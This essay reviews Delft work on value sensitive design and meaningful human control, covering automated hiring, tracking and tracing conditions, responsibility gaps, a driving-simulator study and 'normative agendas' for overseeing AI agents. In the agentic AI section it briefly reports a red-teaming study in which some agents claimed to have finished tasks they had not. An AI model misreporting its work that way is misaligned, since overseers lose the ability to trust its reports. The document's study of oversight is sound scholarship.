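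The authors imagine an applicant, Paul, whose team fell ill during the pandemic, so he and his colleagues covered for one another for months. In a conversation with Michelle, the employer, he can explain what this taught him about teamwork and correct her if she misunderstands. In an automated interview, software scores his face, voice and choice of words, and Michelle may never hear the story unless his score puts him near the top of the list. He loses what the authors call "autonomy over self-representation", the ability to help shape how others see him. Manders-Huits's concern about the person and the profile applies here to a decision about someone's livelihood.

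They conclude that using assessments that impose a fixed view of such traits is scientifically and morally unacceptable. They accept that people also reduce one another to stereotypes, and that conversations take employers more time, especially when a vacancy attracts many applicants. Even so, their comparison with Michelle is somewhat generous to human interviewers, who can be hurried or prejudiced. Their claim that the software cannot interpret Paul's story is also outdated, since language models can now follow such a story and generate questions about it. The moral argument still applies, because an applicant who talks to a better machine may have no say in the score the employer receives.

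More recent experiments suggest that the problem starts before the software calculates anything. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that people emphasise their analytical characteristics when AI assesses them. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2026), which covers research with more than 13,000 participants, they report that applicants also play down empathy and creativity, so their self-presentations become more alike. Aizenberg and van den Hoven had warned in 2020 that employees would adapt to an algorithm's criteria for a good worker if they could not contest its scores. The experiments support the worry about self-representation. They also suggest that a more accurate algorithm would not be enough, because applicants react to the belief that a machine is judging them. They do not test whether software designed with job seekers would avoid the effect.

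TU Delft lists a project on self-representation for job seekers as the practical side of the human rights work. In the master's thesis *Enabling job seekers’ self-representation in job application*, mentored by Aizenberg, Ahn (2022) designed an online platform where applicants would control how they present their skills, motivation, personality and experience. The client works with organisations that support job seekers, so the project began with a practical need. According to the TU Delft NewMedia Centre, the university also turned the research into a four-minute animation for the public. The thesis and animation can spread the idea, but evidence that it improves hiring would have to come from employers who use such a platform.

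### When an AI system embodies a value

A team can specify fairness with great care and still build an unfair system. In 2020 Van de Poel proposed a way to tell whether designers have succeeded. He distinguishes the values they intend, the values a technology embodies and the values that its actual use realises. On his account, a technical object embodies a value *V* if it meets two linked conditions:

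- its designers made it for *V*;
- proper use of the object promotes or respects *V*, because of that design.

A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent floods and it does prevent them. A badly designed pacemaker fails the second of these conditions, however good its makers' intentions were, because it does not work as they intended. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because its makers designed it to cut bread.

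An AI system combines technical objects, people, the institutional rules that people follow, artificial agents that act and adapt on their own, and the coded rules that govern those agents. Hardly anyone designs such a system as a whole. Van de Poel therefore says that the system embodies a value if it is conducive to that value because of the parts that somebody designed to serve it. In hiring, for instance, fairness might depend as much on a rule requiring a recruiter to review every rejection as on the model that ranks the applicants.

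Because this account refers to designers' intentions, it has the awkward implication that a recommendation system that steadily pushes users into echo chambers does not embody untruth or disrespect if nobody meant it to do so. Van de Poel replies that once such harm occurs systematically, designers have a duty to prevent it, and the system then fails to embody the opposite, positive value. This assigns responsibility sensibly, but the people harmed could fairly object that what a system does to them matters more than what its makers intended.

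Learning causes a further difficulty because an artificial agent can adapt until it no longer serves a value its designers built in. Van de Poel calls this "disembodying" the value. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, he also holds that self-learning systems are harder to control than older technology.

### Adapting the method to machine learning

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary tax office. The office trains a neural network to pick out tax returns that may be fraudulent, using details such as the amount owed, past suspicions, age and address. To avoid bias, the designers leave out ethnicity, as well as postcodes, which can reveal it indirectly. But if the network learns from officials' past decisions, it may copy their prejudices. If it learns from which investigations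 uncovered fraud, it may develop a biased rule that nobody wrote and that is hard to find. Training it to select cases fairly as well as effectively makes bias less likely but does not rule it out.

Umbrello and Van de Poel propose three changes to value sensitive design. They add seven principles for socially beneficial AI as norms, including fairness, privacy and step-by-step deployment with testing. They also distinguish between values a system should promote, which they take from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and values it must respect, such as human autonomy. Designers pursue the first as far as they can but treat the second as limits, so a gain in public health could not excuse a serious violation of autonomy. Finally, they extend the method to the system's whole life, with monitoring and redesign. A project would repeat four phases: analysing the context, identifying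 values, formulating requirements, and building and testing prototypes.

They try this out on Corona-Datenspende, an app from Germany's public health institute, which asked people in April 2020 to donate data from their phones and smartwatches, such as heart rate and sleep. The app promotes health, but to avoid harm it must also protect privacy and treat people fairly. Encryption and similar measures cannot deal with every danger. For example, an employer might require staff to install such an app, and its use would then no longer be voluntary. The authors therefore recommend starting with small trials and expanding them step by step, as with new medicines.

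The exercise is a useful illustration of the method but a weak test of it. The authors applied the method after the institute had released the app, so it had no influence on the design. They also discuss the app as a contact-tracing app, although they describe it as mapping possible infections by postcode. Some of their warnings, such as that people might switch off their phones to hide whom they had met, fit contact tracing much better than a postcode map.

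### Values that change after the design

Even a system that stays exactly as its designers built it can become unsatisfactory because people's values change. Van de Poel studied this in a project with funding from the European Research Council. He distinguishes five kinds of change:

- A new value becomes prominent in society, as sustainability did in the later twentieth century.
- An existing value turns out to matter for a technology that seemed unrelated to it.
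- One value gains or loses importance relative to others.
- People come to understand a value differently. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, made bystanders feel watched even when it was not recording, so privacy came to include the space around a person as well as information about her.
- The same value requires something new in practice. A safe plastic ship, for example, has to meet different requirements from a safe steel one.

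The project's publications, listed in the EU's research record CORDIS under *Design for changing values*, range from energy systems and COVID-19 to household robots. Some of its researchers used text mining to trace values over time, and others built computer simulations of how values change. Their work implies that designers need to revise a values hierarchy during a system's life. But monitoring values is open to Manders-Huits's objection that what people value may not be valuable. If applicants grow used to automated interviews and stop objecting, their idea of autonomy may have changed, or they may have given up. A monitoring team would have to decide which, and could not do so from a survey alone.

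### Who decides, and whether it works

Aizenberg and van den Hoven admit that they have not settled who chooses the stakeholders, how to assess consensus or when a team has done enough rounds. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* reports that participants at a session on Tada, a set of values for the use of data in Amsterdam, discussed whether to invite every interest group, which takes a lot of work, or let a smaller group decide and record its reasons. A public record of those reasons would help outsiders object later, but it would help rejected applicants less, because they may not know that software scored them. An employer who designs a hiring system should therefore seek them out at the start.

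Van de Poel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people agree on an arrangement for different reasons. A recruiter might support a right to contest scores because it catches errors, while an applicant supports it out of self-respect. Van de Poel warns that negotiation can favour the powerful and neglect marginalised groups and future generations. In another technique, designers include features that most stakeholders want and avoid those that some strongly oppose. This protects a minority, though a company could also use it to block a safeguard it disliked.

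Aizenberg and van den Hoven chose the EU Charter because it is the most widely shared and institutionalised set of values among the member states. They argue that a global document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would have forced them to stay more abstract. They expect other societies to make different choices and do not want to impose European rights on them. Wide agreement among member states is a good practical reason to choose the Charter for a system that Europeans will use, but a weaker one for software sold worldwide. This reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the Delft distinction between acceptance and acceptability, because wide agreement shows only that Europeans accept the Charter's values, not that those values are acceptable. Van de Poel, more cautiously, thinks that design for values should not commit itself to one moral theory while people disagree and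 are uncertain about morality.

The most serious doubt is about results. Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there seemed to be few good examples of projects that applied design for values from start to finish, with several values at stake, and then evaluated it systematically. He added that there were no good methods for validating whether a design embodies the values its makers intended. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen take up his idea of embodied values for government AI in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, but they are still asking how to implement and validate such values. In *From design intentions to critical practice* (2024), published on the Delft institute's own website, Pozzi and Tacq question the assumption that design proceeds from intended values down to specifications.

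None of the work on hiring, the tax office or the German app shows that a deployed AI system turned out better because its designers used the method. An employer could help test this by comparing a conventional hiring tool with one that designers developed with job seekers, looking at who gets hired, who successfully contests a score and how applicants describe their treatment. Even a favourable result would have limits, since Van de Poel expects that designers will never resolve every ethical problem in advance. He therefore prefers "design for privacy" to "privacy-by-design", which implies that they can.

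## Meaningful human control, 2018 to 2026

Someone has to answer for the harm a system causes, even if its designers couldn't foresee everything it would do. The Delft group's work on this problem centres on meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a UK campaign group. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the debate.

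Article 36 held that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and thus morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, but nobody had a detailed theory of such control, so lawmakers and engineers did not know what to regulate or build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a philosophical theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and, in keeping with design for values, stated it as design requirements.

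### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The familiar safeguard of having a human "in the loop" approve a machine's actions before it takes them does not ensure meaningful control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has too little information to decide anything. Another may have real influence over the machine but misjudge what it can do. Naming such a person as the responsible officer does little to help, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and capacity, so a conviction would be unfair and hard to obtain.

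Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, wants a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another scholar, Roorda, thinks a commander who has followed NATO's targeting procedures keeps control without approving each strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a human close to the action, but they doubt that present procedures secure it. To keep control, a general would have to judge how the weapon will behave on the particular battlefield, whether civilians may be nearby, whether the enemy could hack the weapon and whether her staff could switch it off in time. She may be unable to make these judgments even if a rule requires them.

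### Tracking: wolves, huskies and snow

The theory starts from the debate on free will, and in particular from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of the control people have over their own actions, which they call "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when the process leading to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man may see from his window that somebody needs help and recognise that he ought to go out, but be unable to. He lacks guidance control because the process that produces his behaviour does not respond well enough to reasons. Guidance control does not require a special human power to escape the chain of causes. If responsibility did depend on such a power, handing any decision to a machine might end responsibility for it.

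Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process beyond the human mind. When a commander acts through a weapon, the weapon is part of the process and must respond to reasons too. To explain what "respond" means, they use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A television viewer sees Federer about to beat Nadal at Wimbledon and leaves the room to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer returns, sees Federer win and turns the television off. Federer then wins the real match as well. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but he does not know who won. According to Nozick, a person who knows that *P* has a true belief that also meets two conditions:

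- if *P* were false, she would not believe it;
- if *P* were true, she would believe it.

The viewer fails the first of these, because he would have believed in Federer's victory even if Federer had lost.

In the case of a weapon, *P* could be "there are children at the target", with the weapon's sensors in place of the viewer. In a wide range of circumstances, the sensors should report children if there are any, and not otherwise. The weapon's behaviour should also change with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it holds fire if the children's presence gives its commander a reason to. These two requirements make up the tracking condition. A probabilistic system can meet it, but people must decide how reliable the system must be for its purpose.

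In one of the paper's examples, a machine-learning system classifies photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. But most of the wolf pictures have snow in the background, and the system has learned to detect the snow. It correctly labels a wolf in snow "wolf" and a husky on grass "husky", but it would also label a husky in snow "wolf", so it does not track the animal. More test photographs with the same pattern would not reveal the fault. To find it, an engineer would have to change the background while keeping the animal the same, applying Nozick's "if it were" as a practical test.

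### Tracing: programmers and commanders

Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, ownership, means that a person has taken responsibility for the way she decides. She understands that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to her because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. A brainwashed person responds to reasons but lacks ownership, because the reasons are someone else's.

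People can also be responsible for an outcome because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to groups of people who make and use machines. Van den Hoven had already argued that pilots should check beforehand whether the systems on board will let them do their duty in an emergency. Designers must make such a check feasible. If a pilot could not have discovered a fault, the people who designed or inspected the aircraft may be responsible.

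The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may hold that person responsible for it. One of the paper's military cases shows why the same person must understand both. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take care of the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. Nobody intends to misuse the weapon, but no one meets the whole condition, so there is a responsibility gap. Better training could close the gap without any change to the weapon, which is why the paper treats training and institutions as among the things to design.

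The condition is hard to meet for large systems, where knowledge is spread over many teams. A company could also meet it too easily on paper, by thoroughly briefing one employee who has no power to change the product and leaving her to take the blame.

According to the paper's contribution statement, van den Hoven first conceived the approach and wrote the section on tracking and part of the one on tracing. Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing. The tracking section contains the use of Nozick, so that was probably van den Hoven's contribution.

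### Near and distant reasons

The 2018 theory left open whose reasons a system should track. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to brake is near the action, or "proximal". Her plan to get home safely is more distant, or "distal", and the norms of a society are more distant still. The scale also helps identify who holds the reasons, since drivers usually supply the proximal ones and lawmakers some of the distal ones.

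Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply their account of meaningful human control to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. Tesla argued that the driver had not monitored the car properly, despite several warnings. The car did respond to his immediate reasons. It steered because he had handed over the steering, and it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that because it detected neither the lorry nor that he was in no state to step in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he did not react to the warnings.

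This finding is more useful than "the driver should have paid attention" because an engineer can build it into a design. The scale is less helpful when reasons conflict. It shows that a driver's wish to hurry is closer to the car's behaviour than the speed limit is, but not which should prevail. The paper acknowledges that designers still have to make such moral choices.

### Control over a wrongful act

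Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard meaningful human control as necessary for a morally good system but not sufficient, because a system under such control can still be used to do wrong. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, this attack meets both conditions for meaningful human control. The weapon serves her aims, and she is culpable because she was in control and understood both the weapon's limits and her own responsibility.

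Separating control from good conduct is sensible, but the example fits their definition badly. The tracking condition refers to the relevant *moral* reasons, and the safety of civilians is surely one of them. They can count the attack as controlled only by treating the commander's bad reasons as the relevant ones.

Veluwenkamp (2022), also at Delft, traced this difficulty to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Researchers had mostly interpreted tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argued that Fischer and Ravizza's theory only makes sense with normative reasons, since a drug addict can act on her desires but not on her good reasons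 to stop. On this reading, a system that carries out its user's mistaken intentions is not under meaningful human control.

But then tracking may no longer show who is responsible. Classical utilitarians, for example, hold that everyone has the same moral reason to increase happiness. A self-driving car that responded to this reason would be tracking the driver's reason, the designer's and everybody else's at once. Veluwenkamp considers three ways out:

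- Defenders of the theory could deny that such shared reasons exist, but they would then have to reject many moral theories.
- They could go back to motivating reasons, but would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory.
- They could use tracking only to assess how the system behaves, and leave it to tracing to determine who is responsible.

He prefers the last, which also deals well with the unlawful attack. The weapon fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the presence of civilians, and the attack can be traced directly to the commander. But her attack then no longer counts as being under meaningful human control, which contradicts the 2018 paper's conclusion.

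*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes a further challenge to both conditions, which arises when the reasons do not settle what to do. A system cannot track the better-supported option if neither option has better support. A choice must still be made, and whether a person makes it or leaves it to the machine matters for responsibility.

### Four gaps and four properties

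The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in 2004 as a problem with machines that learn. Nobody can fully predict or control them, so it may be unfair to blame anyone for what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that blame is only part of the problem.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
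| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
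| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits |

A remedy for one responsibility gap may leave the others open. Stricter liability rules, for instance, could compensate the victims of a crash but would not help a doctor explain her diagnosis. A large bureaucracy can also produce a gap using ordinary software that does not learn. The wider list of gaps is useful, though "gap" is a strange word for a lack of active responsibility. Engineers who ignore an obvious danger fail in their active responsibility, but others can still fairly blame them.

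Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to make the theory usable for engineers. The thirteen authors came from AiTech, Delft's programme on the subject, and included Aizenberg, van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp. Starting from tracking and tracing, they worked out four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

1. It has explicit limits on the morally significant situations in which it should operate.
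2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of each other and of their task.
3. A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The researchers illustrate the moral limits with a hammer, which *can* injure someone but *ought* to be used for nails. The other properties are easiest to see in hiring, one of their two scenarios. A recruiter who must answer for rejections but cannot see how the software reached its scores, or change them, has more responsibility than control. A team can use the list to decide what to look for, but people still have to decide what belongs within the moral limits, as with the values hierarchy. The researchers arrived at the properties through discussion across their disciplines, not by testing them on working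 systems.

### Twenty-four drivers in a simulator

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, have since turned three of the properties into questions for drivers. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the university's students and researchers. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, the participants drove along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower vehicles in the face of oncoming traffic. They had a steering wheel but no pedals. After one manual drive, each completed eight drives with automated steering, four in each of two modes:

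- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time.
- In traded control, the automation steers until the driver turns the wheel firmly enough to take over, and resumes after she lets go.

On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. After each drive, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had sufficient control and felt responsible.

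The researchers predicted eight differences in driving behaviour between the modes and confirmed four. With shared control, drivers reacted faster, needed less peak force, kept more time between themselves and a collision, and took over more often. The researchers also made fifteen predictions about how driving behaviour related to drivers' experience, but confirmed only one, that the more drivers and the automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions.

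In fact, the car followed a pre-recorded path that did not adapt to the driver. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. Such tuning may make a car more pleasant to drive, but a manufacturer could also use it to give drivers a false sense of control. Another reason for caution is that drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that late reactions require larger corrections, which may feel more like being in charge.

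The ratings measure how a driver experiences control, whereas the 2018 conditions concern whether the system responds to the right reasons and whether someone actually understands it. The researchers did not ask about the moral limits in the first property, because these were the same in both modes, and they covered responsibility with a single rating and some open questions. They also left out designers, manufacturers and regulators, who have a large part in control according to the theory. The participants knew that the automation might fail, and it failed every time, so they were probably more alert than a commuter whose car has worked well for months. The researchers treat their results as preliminary evidence for the method, not as general findings about drivers.

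### From cars to AI agents

An AI agent that handles someone's correspondence may take dozens of small actions an hour, and approving each of them would defeat the purpose of having it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues, who work in Germany and Oxford, address this problem in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) using Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's concept of distant reasons. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable, since the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students. It tracks her near reasons for declining each meeting but not her distant ones, which include her commitment to supervising students.

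They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It would state the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should consider and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she would inspect the pattern of its actions and revise the agenda. If harm occurred, she would have to answer for the agenda and give her reasons for it, even if she were not to blame.

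Baum and colleagues also reply to Veluwenkamp that the reasons in the agenda belong to a particular person because of her role, as the duty to supervise these students does. Tracking can therefore still help show who is responsible, but only where someone has such a role. This answer works well for the research group, but less well for an agent that thousands of people use with the supplier's default settings, because it may be unclear who is supposed to write the agenda.

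Baum and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested whether people can write and maintain such agendas. They cite a red-teaming study, in which researchers deliberately tried to make agents fail, and some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Inspection that relied on such reports would be of little use. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone using any high-risk agent that cannot meet the proposal's requirements.

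### In European and United Nations policy

Van den Hoven himself brought the idea into European policy as rapporteur for the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), which came out nine days after his paper with Santoni de Sio. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes the group as an independent body that advises the president of the European Commission. Its members wrote that there seemed to be broad agreement that meaningful human control is "essential for moral responsibility", and that nobody can shift this responsibility to technology. They also asked whether people would end up as "moral 'crumple zones'", there only to absorb liability.

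The group's footnote on the principle credited Article 36, not the Delft paper. The group also called for attention to what such control means and how to institute it, which are the questions that the tracking and tracing conditions address. The statement is therefore good evidence of van den Hoven's influence as an adviser, but weaker evidence that policymakers had adopted the theory. It expressed the group's opinion and did not bind the Commission.

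The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the weapons debate. The European group reported in 2018 that most parties to the UN weapons talks in Geneva had endorsed the principle, but Liu and Xu wrote in 2025 that it still had no universally accepted definition and was not part of international humanitarian law.
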